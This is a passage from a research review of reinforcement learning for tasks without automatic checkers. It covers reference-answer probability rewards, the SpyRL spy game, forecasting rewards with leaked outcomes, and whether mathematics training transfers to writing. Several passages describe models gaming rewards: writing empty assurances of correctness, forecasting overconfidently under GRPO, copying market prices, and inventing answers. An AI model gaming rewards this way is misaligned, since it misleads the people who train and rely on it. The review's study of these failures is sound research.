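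Each update has two parts. One reinforces reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable, and the other trains the model to write the reference answer after its own reasoning. For short answers, the second part worked best with a small weight. Tang and colleagues suspect that too much of it teaches the model to memorize answers regardless of its reasoning. For proofs, the second part needed a large weight, and progress stalled without it. They suggest that the reasoning before a proof is usually just an outline, so the model also has to learn to write the full proof. Much of what the model learns from proofs may therefore be ordinary imitation.

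On short-answer mathematics, JEPO did about as well as training with a checker. Tang and colleagues also used a collection in which a program could not check at least 40% of the answers, such as one stating that an inequality holds for every real number. On those questions, JEPO did slightly better than checker-based training, according to a language model that compared the answers. A model trained with JEPO also assigned higher probability to reference proofs from a test set than one given ordinary supervised training. Nobody graded the proofs the model wrote, so this isn't evidence that the model became better at proving theorems.

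*RLP* (2025) applies the same bound to ordinary text. The model writes a thought before predicting the next token, and the thought's score is the log-probability of the token that follows in the text. Any document can then supply reference answers, but any mistakes in it are also treated as correct answers.

### When the reference answer misleads

All these methods get their outside information from the reference text, which protects them from some of the tricks that fool a judge. A model that grades its own mathematics can learn to write empty assurances that its answer is correct, but those assurances shouldn't make a reference answer it hasn't seen, such as 108, any more probable.

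However, a correct answer that differs from the reference may receive very little reward. Suppose the reference proves a theorem by induction. One attempt outlines a correct proof by contradiction, and another outlines an induction with a fatal gap. If the reference proof's tokens have an average probability of 0.30 without reasoning, 0.35 after the first outline and 0.55 after the second, RLPR gives the correct outline a reward of 0.05 and the flawed one 0.25.

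Differences in wording are easier to handle. If the question is whether quantum physics is deterministic and the reference answer is "No", an exact comparison rejects "Quantum physics is not deterministic". The conditional expectation reward can still be high, because the same reasoning makes both answers probable. But it undervalues a sound legal memo that reaches a different conclusion from the expert's, because the memo's reasoning makes the expert's conclusion less probable.

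Tang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning has the advantage over JEPO where a good checker exists. A checker can accept every equivalent form of an answer, whereas JEPO raises the probability of one particular text.

If the reference answer is wrong, RLPR rewards reasoning that leads to the wrong answer. If the reference answer were 96, and 96 also had a probability of 0.10 without reasoning, RLPR would give a reward of 0.80 to reasoning that left out the appetizer and 0 to reasoning that included it.

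### A game with a hidden spy

Another approach is to change the task so that part of it has a known solution. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls this reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards, or RLSVR. Their version, SpyRL, is based on the party game Who Is the Spy?

Five language models in training play a game in which they summarize the same government report. The program picks one at random as the spy and hides a continuous 20% of the spy's copy. After all five have written a summary, each reads the others' summaries and votes for the player who seems to have had incomplete material. Because the program picked the spy, it can check every vote. A correct vote earns a reward of 1, and a wrong vote earns 0.

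The writers' rewards depend on how many votes they receive. If the spy gets $m_u$ votes, writer $j$ gets $m_j$, and the four fully informed writers get $\bar m$ on average, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{spy}} = -\beta\,(m_u - \bar m), \qquad r_j = \frac{\beta}{4}(m_u - \bar m) - \lambda\,(m_j - \bar m)$$

where $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are weights. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes and one informed writer gets two:

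| Writer | Votes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The spy | 3 | −2.5 |
| The informed writer under suspicion | 2 | −0.875 |
| Each of the other three | 0 | +1.125 |

The rewards add up to zero, so writers can gain only at one another's expense. The algorithm then subtracts the usual reward for each role, because a spy would otherwise lose points for having less to work with. Training on the mathematical version of the game raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 41.4% to 50.4% with this correction, but lowered it to 37.5% without it.

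Only the voters' rewards depend on a recorded fact, which is who saw the incomplete copy. The writers' rewards come from the votes, which are a model's opinions about other texts. SpyRL therefore still uses a judge, which it trains on a question with a known answer and then applies to a question without one. The only outside information is the source documents and the program's record of who saw the incomplete copy.

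### Does winning require good writing?

A fully informed writer avoids suspicion by showing knowledge of the whole document, which is part of what makes a summary good. But the writer could also show this knowledge by packing in as many details as possible, which might make the summary tedious to read. For stories, the program hides part of the writing prompt, so a dull story could avoid suspicion by mentioning everything in the prompt.

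The game also can't expose a fault that all the players share. In a legal version, the spy might receive a case file missing the page with the accident date. A memo that overlooked the filing deadline would then look suspicious. But if the model misunderstands the law on deadlines, all five memos will contain the same mistake, which won't help anyone find the spy.

Wang, Shi and colleagues found, in 100 games for each of the two writing tasks, that players who received more votes had written worse texts on average, as judged by GPT-4o. This comparison includes the spies, who are expected to write worse texts and attract more votes, so it is weaker evidence that votes distinguish good texts from bad ones among the informed writers.

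The human evaluation is more convincing. Ten PhD students ranked stories for 400 prompts without knowing which model had written each story. They preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original in 80% of comparisons on one benchmark and 85% on the other. According to GPT-4o, the trained model also wrote about as well as one trained with GPT-4o as a rubric judge, winning 48 to 49% of comparisons.

No humans evaluated the summaries. The summaries overlapped more with reference summaries, and GPT-4o preferred them, but neither result shows that they contain fewer false statements.

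An experiment with the mathematical version, in which players write and solve problems based on a text, tested how much the hidden fact matters. Full training raised Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500 from 68.2% to 79.5%. The score reached only 71.6% when players voted without a spy in the game, and 72.3% with frozen voters. Most of the gain therefore depended on training the voters on a question with a known answer.

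### Forecasts that later come true or false

For some questions, the outside information is what happens next. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and later added 100,000 automatically generated questions. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability $p$ that the event would happen. Its reward was $-(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

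The average squared error on 1,265 later questions fell from 0.215 to 0.190, with the forecasts of seven runs combined. Always answering 50% would have given an error of 0.25. The error was 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market's prices.

As with survival forecasts, the reward for any one forecast is noisy, and averaging over many questions should remove the noise. GRPO's division by the standard deviation interferes with this, however. Suppose the true chance is 70%, and a group contains two forecasts, 70% and 90%:

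| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for forecasting 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for forecasting 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Advantage of the 90% forecast, without division | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Advantage of the 90% forecast, with division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

An honest forecast earns a higher average reward than an overconfident one. But standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which makes a small win count as much as a large loss, so training favours overconfidence. Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale with standard GRPO, compared with 7.9% without the division. The model trained without it sometimes wrote gibberish, and they had to add penalties for that.

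Yes-or-no questions add more noise to the reward, because bad reasoning often reaches the right answer by luck. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, therefore used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into questions with many possible answers, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. About 52,000 questions remained after filtering. A small language model compared the forecasting model's answers with the real outcomes. The grader was still a model, but it only had to match short answers such as names, and it was right in at least 95% of cases.

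They also confirmed that the calibration reward $c - (q-c)^2$ can discourage guessing. A model trained with this reward answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a further point for each correct answer made unlikely guesses more worthwhile and reduced this to about 4%. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model had a better calibration score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on a test set of 302 questions.

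### Delay and leaked answers

These projects mostly use events that happened after the model's training data ended, so they don't have to wait long for rewards. The outcomes can still leak into training.

News websites update old articles, and search engines may rank pages using later information, so live search can leak the outcome a model is meant to forecast. Chandak and colleagues instead used fixed monthly copies of news sites and excluded articles from the last month before each outcome. They also generated questions, and more than 40% of those selected contained the answer. Training without removing these leaks made the model worse at forecasting.

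The choice of questions can also reveal the outcome. If a question asks whether something will happen before the end of next year, and a dataset compiled today lists it as resolved, the event has probably happened, because the question could usually resolve to "no" only at the deadline. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions whose original closing date had passed. They also trained on each question only once, in chronological order, because a second pass taught the model what had happened instead of how to forecast it.

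*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rules out leaked answers by training on events that haven't happened yet. At 8 p.m. each day, the model searches the web and makes forecasts for the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, assigns rewards and updates the model. Three open models improved over successive rounds. However, the questions have to resolve quickly.

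### What the forecasting results are worth

A forecaster also needs good evidence. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic describes training GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions. When the model had prepared research and forecasting tools, training raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The final score was level with the best general models in the comparison. Without the research and tools, the gain was only 3 points.

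Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, included the search for evidence in the training. Their model learned from 2,113 Polymarket questions, with filters to block pages that revealed the outcome. They report that it beat every leading model they tested, with an average squared error of 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so neither model was more accurate on these questions than a forecaster with no information. The questions were hard because the researchers excluded any that traders considered nearly settled. Training improved calibration more clearly, reducing the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 0.185 to 0.128.

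The researchers hid the market price from the models. When the models could see it, they all moved towards the crowd's forecast, which scored 0.189, and none reliably beat it. If a reward depends on forecast accuracy, a model can earn it by copying a good forecast instead of doing research.

Success at predicting past events may also not carry over to new ones. According to *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, top human forecasters still beat individual AI systems on live questions as of May 2026, and most claims that AI had matched them came from tests on events whose outcomes were already known. Stronger models have come out since.

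Forecasting rewards also leave most of a written answer unscored. A model could write a memo about a lawsuit and estimate the client's chance of winning. The court's decision could eventually be used to score the estimate, but a 70% forecast would earn the same reward whether the memo was careful or careless. Chandak and colleagues left out long written forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them.

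## Does training on checkable tasks help with tasks that cannot be checked?

The lack of an automatic check for legal memos would matter less if training on mathematics and code also made models better at writing such memos. In controlled experiments, this training often helps with other reasoning problems. Results for factual accuracy conflict, and there is little evidence that the training improves writing.

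### Do all capabilities rise together?

Researchers argued over this question in June 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that "squishier" capabilities, such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, have so far improved along the same curve as everything else the company can measure. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks Anthropic staff gave it reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

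A task described as "open-ended" here can still be checkable. In one example, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the debugging flag responsible. Nobody had told Claude how to find the cause, but anyone could see whether the jobs still crashed. Another Claude model also decided which sessions counted as successes.

A second test comes closer to measuring judgment. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models what they would do next. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for the later Mythos Preview. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models improved at a task that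 has no answer key, although the judge could partly make up for that by knowing the outcome.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied that hard-to-verify tasks improve less and may level off lower. Both sides could be right, because curves that rise together at first can have different ceilings. A common formula for performance after an amount $C$ of training compute is

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

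where $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute that takes performance halfway to the ceiling, and $B$ the steepness. Here are two invented tasks that both start at 20%, with $B = 1$:

| Compute | Ceiling 90%, $C_{\text{mid}} = 10$ | Ceiling 60%, $C_{\text{mid}} = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 27% |
| 2 | 32% | 31% |
| 10 | 55% | 47% |
| 100 | 84% | 58% |

Early scores don't show which task will stall. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty with real training runs in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. A formula with a ceiling and one without fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well, and differed only when the researchers extended the runs to 350 steps. Predictions for mathematics held up, but those for programming and planning were less reliable. An early rise in scores on both checkable and hard-to-verify tasks is therefore weak evidence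 about where scores on the hard-to-verify ones will end up.

### Cheap, repeatable practice

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that verifiability is only half of what matters. His example is computer use, in which a model operates websites and applications. Checking whether a model ordered the right item from an online shop is easy, yet he found that models had improved much more slowly at computer use than at programming.

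Patel thinks this is because programming is easier to practise. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and let them all attempt the same change. But Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising the same checkout on its site. Developers can build replicas of popular websites, but this takes a lot of labour. Patel expects faster progress once models can build the replicas themselves.

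Training tasks have to be easy to repeat because a model learns so little from each attempt. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a model may have to write thousands or even millions of tokens before a check gives it a single bit of information. Nobody can rerun a lawsuit a thousand times to find out which argument won it, so better grading of legal memos would solve only part of the problem. Patel calls it "an open empirical question" whether training on repeatable tasks will carry over to work such as litigation.

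### Progress on freelance projects

People can grade whole projects that no program could. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and measured how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

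This is a large improvement on work without an answer key, but the result doesn't show what caused it. Between releases, a company can change the pretraining text and the model's size, training tasks, tools and the computation it uses on each project. The company may also have trained the model on similar projects with human grades or rubrics, in which case the rise would be evidence for those rewards and not for transfer from mathematics. Many projects also have parts that a program can check, such as whether a file opens or a budget adds up.

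A proper test would be to train copies of one model, changing only the rewards, and then have people grade the work without knowing which copy produced it. Several groups have trained small models this way, but they graded the work with automatic tests or model judges instead of people.

### What happens after training only on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone and tested it on other tasks. Cheng and colleagues later trained the same model on problems from the same project, and also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B. Here are the scores before and after training:

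| Test | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
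| Recognizing hallucinations (HaluEval) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

The two Qwen experiments gave conflicting results on hallucination. Huan and colleagues' model reached 55.7% on AIME 2024 and the other only 33.1%, so training went further in the first, but neither study establishes whether this explains the conflict. HaluEval measures whether a model can recognize a hallucination, not how often it writes one. Guessing between two choices would score about 50%, so a score near 36% suggests that the untrained Qwen model often failed to give a verdict the scoring program could read. Some of the change in either direction may therefore come from the format of the answers.

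The same caution applies to CoQA. Huan and colleagues summarize transfer with an index, which divides the average relative gain on a group of other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics:

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tasks}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}}$$

Their model scored 29.3 on the transfer index for tasks that need little reasoning, but one test, CoQA, accounts for nearly nine tenths of the total gain in this group. The model's CoQA score almost tripled from a very low start. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5.

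Imitation did more damage than reinforcement learning. When both groups trained Qwen to copy a stronger model's solutions to math problems, its HaluEval score fell to between 0 and 3.3. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) attributes extra hallucinations to reinforcement learning. But several of the reasoning models it compares with ordinary ones had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so its comparisons can't separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

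Transfer also depends on whether the new task requires the same actions as the training task. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes separate training runs on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and tool use, all starting from one 4-billion-parameter model. Mathematics training raised the model's GPQA score from 42.7% to 58.5%, more than training on science questions did. But it raised the score on a tool-use test only from 50.1% to 50.3%, probably because solutions to mathematics problems contain no tool calls. Training on tool use raised that score to 59.1%. Every test in the study could be checked automatically, so the study did not measure transfer to writing.

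A question can be harder when it is asked in a form that is less convenient to check. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions in mathematics and engineering (*Reasoning over mathematical objects*, 2026). Scores fell from 69.1% to 62.9% for OpenAI's o3 and from 69.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-235B. Some models had been working backwards from the options. A model trained on multiple-choice law questions could learn the same shortcut.

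### Why the same training can help and harm

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by treating an answer as two choices. The model picks a strategy, then carries it out. In their idealized theory, reinforcement learning keeps the strategies that worked best on similar training problems, drops the rest, and leaves the relative odds of the survivors unchanged. If $S$ is the set of surviving strategies and $M$ the set that would work on a new question, the probability of choosing one that works is

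$$P = \frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model's probability before training. Suppose a model works through a question step by step 50% of the time, answers from memory 20% of the time and says "I don't know" 30% of the time. Mathematics training rewards the first two and never the third:

| Strategy | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Work step by step | 50% | 71% |
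| Answer from memory | 20% | 29% |
| Say "I don't know" | 30% | 0% |

The model becomes more likely to work out a restaurant bill correctly. But when someone asks for the name of a village schoolteacher that is not in any record, it now always invents one. Scoring answers as right or wrong already encourages guessing, and here the model also guesses on questions it never trained on.

Real training doesn't remove strategies so completely. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers per question from Qwen before and after training, on 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the earlier 16, but those strategies may have been rare before training rather than new.

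### Writing and everyday requests

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested several public models whose developers had focused on mathematics and similar reasoning. On chat and creative writing, these models scored 10 to 25 points lower on average than models the researchers trained with a reward model on about 7,500 real user requests. The models also differed in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to mathematics training alone.

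Their matched pairs are more informative because both models in a pair trained on the same requests with the same reward model, but only one wrote out its reasoning before answering. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reasoning raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general requests, from 45.6 to 58.7. The creative writing score barely changed, from 83.6 to 84.3, and for a related model it fell from 84.2 to 80.9. Long written reasoning, which developers had mostly trained on mathematics and code, can therefore help with everyday requests when models are rewarded for their answers to those requests. Language models did most of the grading, and neither comparison tests whether the advice in an answer is sound.

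### Can a judge carry its skill over?

Judging may be the skill that transfers. A model could learn to judge on problems with known answers, then grade responses to problems without them. Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues present a method in *RLLM* that could do this, though they tested only part of the idea.

They had Qwen3-1.7B answer hard mathematics problems, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each answer right or wrong. Qwen3-32B then learned to predict the labels, with a reward of 1 for each match. Its accuracy on held-out answers rose from 70% to 81%. Finally, it graded Qwen3-1.7B's answers to 3,000 problems without seeing reference answers, and those grades served as the reward. This table shows the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics contests after training with different graders:

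| Grader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2% |
| Rule-based checker with reference answers | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, the policy's own starting model | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained to judge | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to judge | 43.4% |

The rule-based checker did badly because the researchers had chosen problems whose answers it couldn't compare reliably. On easier-to-check problems it reached 39.6%. The trained judge therefore made good use of problems that a program could not mark. But most of the gain came from using a larger model. Training the small model to judge its own answers improved its verdicts only from 56.6% to 56.9%.

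For open-ended requests, Whitehouse and colleagues used an ordinary copy of Qwen3-1.7B to compare answers in pairs, rather than the judge they had trained on mathematics. Training on 1,000 requests raised the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 37.5% to 43.9%, and its creative-writing win rate on another benchmark from 6.9% to 14.7%. Training with one conventional reward model gave a similar creative-writing win rate, 15.8%. These results, which again come from model judges, support self-judging by comparison, but they don't show that learning to judge mathematics helps a model judge prose. The researchers leave training a judge for open-ended tasks to future work.

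In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-32B to judge mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B, then used its grades to train Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-1.7B reached only 41.1% and 40.4%, respectively, slightly less than with the untrained judge. The judge's new skill did not carry over to another model's answers in the same subject, which gives reason to doubt that it would carry over to something as different as a legal memo.
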